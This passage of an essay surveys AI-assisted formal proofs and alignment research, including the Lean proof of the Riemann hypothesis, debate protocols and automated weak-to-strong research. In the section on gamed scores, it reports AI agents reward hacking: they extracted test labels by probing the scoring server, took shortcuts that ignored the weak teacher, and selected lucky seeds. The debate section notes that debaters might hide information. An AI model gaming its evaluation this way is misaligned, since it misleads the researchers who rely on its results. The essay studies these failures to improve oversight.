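Sutherland also listed the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses.

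The question about kernel bugs had become more urgent that summer. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's official kernel accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the error to a missing check in the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura's team posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. The episode suggests that using several checkers, as Giammona proposed, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

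A stronger precaution is to prove that the checker itself is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes creating con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, since the two compilers are very unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche took just over three minutes to check the Riemann proof, and nanoda took 28.

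AI did a lot of this checking too. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If these had been the only checks, people would have been relying on Claude to check its own work. But the official kernel and nanoda are older programs that anyone with a large enough computer can run without any AI, and an error would have to get past them as well.

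### Twenty lines that people still have to read

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses from a statement of the Riemann hypothesis one at a time to show what each was for. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because $\zeta(-2)=0$ and $-2$ doesn't have real part $\tfrac12$.

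The clause $s\neq1$ excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function, describe the problem in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis lacked the clause until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, $s=1$ would have been a counterexample and the formal statement would have been trivially false. The value is about $-0.977$, so the clause makes no difference, but the experts who wrote the statement had missed the issue, and other experts found it by reading.

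Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The statements about these functions were new, so they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. One of them covers zeros with $0<\operatorname{Re}(s)<1$. It would be false if the first $<$ were $\leq$, because one of these functions, $(1-2^{-s})\,\zeta(s)$, is zero at $s=2\pi i/\ln 2$, which has real part 0.

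In all, a person has to read about twenty lines to know what the 17 million lines prove. They also have to trust the Mathlib definitions that those twenty lines rely on, which many people have used and checked. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a 76,000-line version of the proof with the same statements. It uses a later version of Mathlib in which some underlying definitions differ, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two sets of definitions are equivalent.

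Other theorems require people to read much more to check the statement. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. But an acceptance test should be trustworthy before the AI submits its answer. A lemma about AI training would probably need new definitions too, so its statement may be closer to these cases than to the Riemann hypothesis.

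Sometimes nobody has made sure that the code states the theorem the paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

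### Who held which part of the design authority

| Part of design authority | Fermat | Riemann |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Anthropic's team | Alpöge |
| Divide the problem | The published proof for the major steps, Claude for the rest | Alpöge for the line of attack, Claude for much of the rest |
| Write the acceptance test | The authors of Mathlib and of the checkers | The same people, with Buzzard's four questions |
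| Judge the answer with understanding | Number theorists, who have understood Wiles's argument since the 1990s | Nobody yet, for the proof as a whole |
| Decide whether to adopt it | Mathlib's maintainers, who have not taken in the code | The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the theorem |

Humans controlled the acceptance test more securely than any other part of the work, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's statement was public before Alpöge and Claude began, and Buzzard published his questions without knowing that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about to appear.

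Mathematicians can rely on Fermat's Last Theorem without wanting Claude's 13 million lines in Mathlib, the shared library they have to maintain. The Next Web reports that Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and that it had about 3,000 open contributions. So people still control what enters the library, but they can review contributions only as fast as they can read them.

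The two cases differ most in how well people understand why the theorem is true. Number theorists could still explain Fermat's Last Theorem if every copy of the code vanished, but nobody could yet do the same for the Riemann hypothesis.

### The dispute over unread proofs

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results, all of which appeared on 20 November, by how well people have "digested" them. The best digested is about the Euler equations for an ideal fluid without friction, and has a human-readable proof. The second is about the Navier–Stokes equations for ordinary fluids. Its paper has a clear strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof is the least digested and exists only as Lean code. Tao expects digesting it to take some time,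 but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help.

In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He thought most of the problem's value lay in what people would learn from finding the answer, because engineers already simulate fluids well and a yes or no would change little in practice.

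De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a sequence of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Until recently the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. They argue that a formal proof without the ideas is an answer, and not yet a solution. They add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof traditionally lets people check a theorem for themselves, at least in principle. A reader of the Riemann result has to trust several computer programs instead.

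The Association for Human Mathematics goes further in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), arguing that no person can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that this way of working seems designed to excuse people from responsibility for science. It also claims that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. This claim was already weak when the statement appeared, on the day the proof was released, and checks the next day largely refuted it. The complaint about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because Alpöge can answer for having released the proof but could not yet explain all of it.

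Yet certainty is enough for many purposes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Their conclusions now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone reads the proof. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, though he thought extracting the proof's ideas would take years. Anthropic argues that formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces, but agrees that they shouldn't replace explanations.

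A readable argument can also be wrong. Hours after Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after making it public, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

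A team that delegates a lemma gains more from a formal proof, even one nobody reads, than from being told only that the lemma is true. If the design changes, the team can weaken an assumption, recompile, and see which steps fail. An AI may even be able to repair them. But someone must first think of a change to try, and knowing which changes are worth trying usually comes from understanding why the lemma is true.

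People may now acquire that understanding faster, partly with the help of AI. Two days after the release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with three AI systems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide as a work in progress that derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses. The draft states all thirteen in classical terms but proves none of them outright.

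## Alignment lemmas that could be handed to an AI

AI has already proved at least one alignment lemma in Lean. It comes from research on natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds, including AI systems, would arrive at the same concepts. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are two observations, such as two photographs of the same street. A natural latent is a variable that captures what they have in common. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about $Y$ from $X$, and someone who sees either observation can work out the latent. A latent is deterministic if it is an exact function of the observations, and stochastic if it has some randomness of its own. According to the lemma, if a roughly natural stochastic latent exists, so does a roughly natural deterministic one.

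David Lorell and John Wentworth once thought they had proved that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one with errors at most nine times larger, but two other researchers found a flaw. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell (2026) describes spending about a month getting language models to prove the result in Lean. The models succeeded, but with a factor of 1,771 instead of 9. Readers, several of whom also used AI, have since brought the factor below 7.

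The lemma also shows that the statement needs care. Another researcher had formalized the same conjecture without AI before Lorell's proof appeared, and the proof also covered that version, which is good evidence that Lorell's statement is the intended one. In a later extension, a contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a bound for any number of observations, read the definitions and was satisfied with them, and only afterwards noticed that the bound applied to a weaker kind of natural latent than the one intended.

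One reader wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent separates $X$ and $Y$ just as well as the stochastic one and only the other errors grow. Claude refuted this with a small example in which $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ is a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent can reveal $X$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise reveal nothing, so it has only $\lambda$ times the error of always revealing $X$. A deterministic latent can't mix the two options, so its error is $1/\lambda$ times as large, and this ratio has no upper limit. The reader then knew which version of the claim to give up, but doubted that the problem was particularly important to the wider research agenda.

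### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, relies more heavily on a conjecture of its own. ARC wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure, in a form that a computer could use to estimate quantities such as the chance of a rare catastrophic output. This requires that such explanations exist, though people wouldn't have to understand them. ARC thinks they do exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

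In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If $C$ behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so

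$$\Pr[P(C)]\approx(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is about 1 in $10^{445}$. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it, because zeros at the end of the input become ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time (its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the circuit), which receives $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$ and behaves as follows:

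- For every $C$ that has the property $P$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

For example, a random circuit could have $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, with each gate chosen at random from the $8!$ reversible gates on three bits.

The advice is a kind of explanation that can be weaker than a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$ has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%, and there may be no further structure that distinguishes such circuits that have the property from those that don't. $V$ must accept every circuit that has the property, so it will also have to accept some that don't.

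ARC took three attempts to reach this statement. It began with circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. A second version fixed this, but both versions wrongly assumed that random circuits behave like random functions. ARC thinks reversible circuits avoid both problems, and it would revise the conjecture again if someone found another trick.

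Suppose ARC gives the conjecture to an AI. A proof may be impossible. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The conjecture is a weak form of the claim that NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short, checkable proof of this. If that claim were true, $V$ could check such a proof, and the conjecture would hold. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP. This implies P ≠ NP, so a refutation would also resolve the most famous open problem in computer science.

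No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by late 2026. AI has settled other questions in complexity theory. For example, it proved an exponential parallel repetition theorem for quantum games, one of the results listed in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Smaller requests are more promising. People could propose a particular $V$ and ask an AI for a circuit that breaks it, or ask what follows if the conjecture is true. The human-written post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves a lemma of the second kind, that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption.

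A refutation of the conjecture might lead ARC to give up on explaining neural networks this way and change direction. A working $V$ could provide a formal language for the explanations ARC wants, but only if its advice points to the structure of the circuit. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. So even if an AI returned a $V$ that provably met both conditions, someone would have to understand how it worked before drawing any conclusion about neural networks.

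The conjecture is also some way from the networks that people use. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, bring it closer by replacing random circuits with random neural networks. They prove that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function $\sigma$, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and satisfies

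$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

Tanh meets this condition, while the widely used ReLU meets it only after a shift. These networks are untrained, however, and ARC aims to explain trained ones.

A good explanation of a trained network's performance could still omit dangerous behavior such as scheming, a model's hidden pursuit of its own goals. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited size would have to include scheming, which contributes nothing to the performance ARC wants to explain, while leaving out countless other things that also contribute nothing. Someone who had returned to ARC later replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

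*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganized its work in 2025 around a new goal, outperforming random sampling as a way to understand a network's outputs. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss it, but an estimate based on the model's internals might not. ARC considers this goal more concrete and more directly useful than its earlier ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the new approach has produced many concrete technical problems. These may now be better candidates for delegation than the original conjecture.

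### A debate with a guarantee

In AI debate, two AIs argue about whether an answer is right and a person judges. When the answer is too complicated to judge directly, one debater divides it into subclaims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the person to judge directly.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing the question so that nobody can find the error. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. But to find the false claim they would have to factor the number, which is too hard for either of them. The honest debater can only guess, and nearly always picks a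 range where the claim is true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, still divides the claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only assigns them probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. If one of $q$ subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice can't estimate the chances any better, so she earns very little by continuing.

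The guarantee depends on stability. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so $\rho=4$. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one error would be enough, and $\rho$ would be 50.

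For a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is $\rho$-stable, she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most $a/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$. Here $a$ is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

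If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, her best strategy is therefore to answer nearly every question correctly. Bob's work grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each step, so each step can have only a few. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 with three subclaims and over a billion with ten.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. Anyone who had asked an AI to prove the original version would have needed to change the statement as well as the proof.

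*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, improves on the result. In its protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her decomposition is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to dispute. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable aren't, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim if he randomly picks a study she counted as favourable. Over $d$ levels his chance is at least $\rho^{-d}$, so about $\rho^d$ repetitions are enough to catch her. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

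They also prove that no protocol can do this with substantially fewer than $\rho^d$ queries if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but assumes nothing about how people reach them. Designers who want a protocol with substantially fewer queries therefore know that they have to make some assumptions about how people reach judgements. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers for both guarantees and impossibility results like this one. People seem to have made the advances on these theorems themselves so far, but extending them would be a natural task for an AI.

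No proof covers the remaining steps to a safe system. Both theorems rely on human judgement of the simplest claims, so if the judges share a mistaken belief, debaters will earn rewards for agreeing with it. The theorems also don't establish whether the most important alignment questions have stable decompositions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in their subclaims.

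The 2025 proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to train him, because its construction needs the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the whole protocol, using reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory and still found misaligned incentives. A model that answers honestly in debates could also behave differently when it acts in the world, where nobody is scoring its claims.

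### A world model, a specification and a certificate

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose proving that an AI's actions meet a safety specification. People audit the specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. An AI then supplies a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a certificate that the policy meets the specification in that model.

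Suppose the policy controls a power grid, and the specification is that the chance of a blackout must be at most 1 in 1,000. The certificate could be a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state $s$ of the grid and meets three conditions:

$$B(s)\ge 0,\qquad B(s)\ge 1\ \text{if } s \text{ is a blackout},\qquad \mathbb{E}[B(s')\mid s]\le B(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state under the policy. The last condition means that $B$ doesn't rise on average. It follows that, starting from $s_0$, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most $B(s_0)$, so a starting value of 0.001 is enough. Finding $B$ may take an enormous search, but as with a Lean proof, people only have to check the result.

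The expected value in the last condition is calculated from the world model. If the model omits storms, the certificate can be valid even for a grid that fails in storms every winter.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out in 2024 to demonstrate the approach in applications such as power grids and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs in this way. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for the proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

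Ammann (2026), who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

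Progress in AI has therefore helped most with the part the programme always meant to delegate. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Part of the programme is developing ways to help them, such as by pointing out hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a city's. In an earlier American project, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter, but none of this work certifies a frontier AI model.

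### The dispute over proofs about the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their basic argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that biology and much else in the world have no complete set of rules to reason from. For instance, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists. Even with perfect rules, the proof would also require accurate data about the starting conditions.

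Defenders respond partly by reducing what has to be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they obey certain rules, which requires a model of the computer but not of everyone it might affect. A world model can also allow for ignorance by including a range of possibilities, and the policy must then be safe in all of them. The real world may still fall outside that range, so Ammann describes a monitor that checks whether observations fit the model, along with a backup controller.

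These replies work well for a power grid, where engineers know the physics and can usually agree on what counts as a failure. They work much less well for an AI that gives advice or does research, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful idea. Considering a wide range of possibilities doesn't help if the specification leaves out the harm, and a backup controller can't undo the effects of bad advice that people have already followed.

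Neural networks pose a separate difficulty, because nobody can tell what a large one does by reading its billions of parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a network on a skill, using AI to extract the algorithm it learned as an ordinary program, and then proving properties of that program. Researchers have done this with small networks, but not with a large language model.

Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026 to automate much of alignment theory, largely accepts the objection that choosing which theorems to prove is the hard part. It says this choice takes judgement, and that current models have less of it than the best human researchers. It wants theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, rather than guarantees for neural networks, along with experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Resolution's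 *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

On this view, a theorem about a simplified system can still be worth delegating, because it helps people decide which research directions to pursue. Resolution says a proof is worth a thousand experiments, but it also expects its theories to remain simplified enough that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

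## Experiments run by AI under a protocol fixed by people

Many alignment questions call for a measurement instead of a proof, and two kinds of experiment are particularly easy to hand over. In a sweep, researchers repeat the same training run with different values of a setting and compare the results. The learning-rate request, with five schedules and three training runs for each, was a small sweep. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much each part contributes. Suppose a monitor combines four signals and catches 95% of misleading answers. If it still catches 95% without the first signal but only 70% without the second, the second signal matters and the first may be unnecessary. (Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job, because the system copes without either one but not without both.)

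An AI can run such experiments with little judgement of its own if people have written a full protocol. At a minimum, the protocol should fix:

- the question, including which models and settings to compare
- the metric
- the data splits, meaning which examples are for training, which for comparing versions along the way, and which for the final test
- the budget of runs and computing time
- the stopping rule, which determines when the experiment ends.

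It is easy to leave a stopping rule out of the protocol. If two schedules are equally good and an AI keeps adding runs, each will almost certainly be ahead at some point, so an AI that can stop whenever it chooses can report either one as better. The protocol also needs a rule for crashed runs, because an AI that chooses which of them to count or repeat could produce a false winner in a similar way.

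### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic fixed the problem and the metric but let AI agents invent the methods. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

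The metric was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR). Let $w$ be the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ the strong student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and $s$ its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. Then

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered $4.6/20=0.23$ of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

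People chose two small open models, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with about four billion, so that each training run took less than two hours. They also built three tasks made up of two-way choices: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and whether code was correct. The agents worked on the chat task, while people kept the other two for later. The agents never received the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score.

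To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents could devise new ones. Still, the agents did the research that led from the question to the score. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results, and shared findings and code on a forum. They usually also ran ablations on their own methods, which removed most of the parts that had no effect.

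Some of the resulting methods are simple. One, which scored 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all the examples with smaller steps. Another, which scored 0.75, uses the student's internal representations of the examples. The teacher's label for an example is probably reliable if examples with similar representations have the same label, so the method favours such examples and discards the half that score worst on this and related measures. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but they could still follow it. They report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

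The amount of direction people gave the agents made a large difference to their results. In the main experiment, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) they still reached almost three times the human score. But in development runs, agents did worse when people prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing, because they had to commit to full training runs before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly. In this case, people could keep control of the problem and the acceptance test, and the agents did better when people didn't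 dictate the steps.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had collected the code from several models so that one model's style wouldn't reveal which solutions were correct, but one agent grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were mostly right. Because of these tricks, people chose the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main experiment.

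Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server for the five test examples they were least sure about. They submitted their predictions, changed one, and submitted again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right, and if it fell, the old one was. With 1,000 test examples and the 20-point gap above, one change moves the PGR by 0.005, which is easy to see in a precise score. The oracle designs of the 2010s limited how many bits an AI could send to people. Here people also needed to limit how many bits about the test they sent to the AI, because each precise score could reveal another label.

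None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after people patched the environment. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacks it describes, and concludes that automated research needs both tests that the agents can't tamper with and people who inspect the methods as well as the results. Inspecting the methods matters because a student that always picks the most common answer really does score well, and a person can reject it only if they know that the purpose was to learn from a weak teacher.

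### Why the best result looks better than it is

Another trick was to pick random seeds that happened to score well. A seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this.

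An honest search also benefits from luck. Suppose an AI tests 150 methods that are all equally good. Method $i$ gets the score

$$X_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le 150} X_i\Big]\approx\mu+2.6\,\sigma.$$

If every method is really 70% accurate and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear to be about 75% accurate. The winner's lead over the true accuracy is about $1.5\sigma$ with 10 methods and $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000, so a larger search makes the problem worse, though slowly. Even if the AI reports the winner's score honestly, the apparent improvement will be entirely due to luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment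 Failures*, where they compare people's results with the best of roughly 150 methods from the agents.

Methods usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the mean is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the spread between methods equals the spread of the noise ($\tau=\sigma$), half of the lead is luck. If the noise has twice the spread of the methods, four fifths of the lead is luck.

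A held-out test removes this bias by measuring the winner again on data that was not used to choose it. The noise in the new data did not affect which method won, so in the first example the expected score falls from about 75% to 70%. Repeating the training with new seeds helps but is not enough, because a method can also be lucky in its test examples, and those stay the same.

The held-out test loses its value if people or agents use it to choose between methods. If the team tests 20 finalists on it and adopts the best, the same problem recurs on a smaller scale. Wen and colleagues concede that something similar happened to their own test set. The agents could request as many scores as they liked, so they ended up using the test data in their search. Luck is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the final figure is probably too high.

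Testing on new data also won't expose a shortcut that works on the new data. For mathematics and coding, part of the test data came from a different source or a harder set of problems than the training data, but some of the agents' shortcuts still worked on it. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem tends to be right whichever competition the problem comes from. To expose a shortcut, a held-out test therefore has to differ from the original in whatever the shortcut exploits, which is difficult to arrange before anyone has thought of the shortcut.

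### New tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods for the chat task to the two tasks they had kept back, allowing changes only to hyperparameters. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code.

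They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and corrects the labels before training. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

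Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's preferences well enough, because they asked it to answer A or B immediately, without reasoning first. That is plausible, and the trial tested only one idea, so the others might still work. Still, the production trial is the closest of these tests to the use people would care about, and it found no clear benefit. The agents had become very good at one pair of small models and one dataset. A team planning similar work therefore has reason to include several models and datasets in the search and to hold out at least one of each.

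### Agents with a freer hand

Two later studies left more of the research to the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was prepared for.

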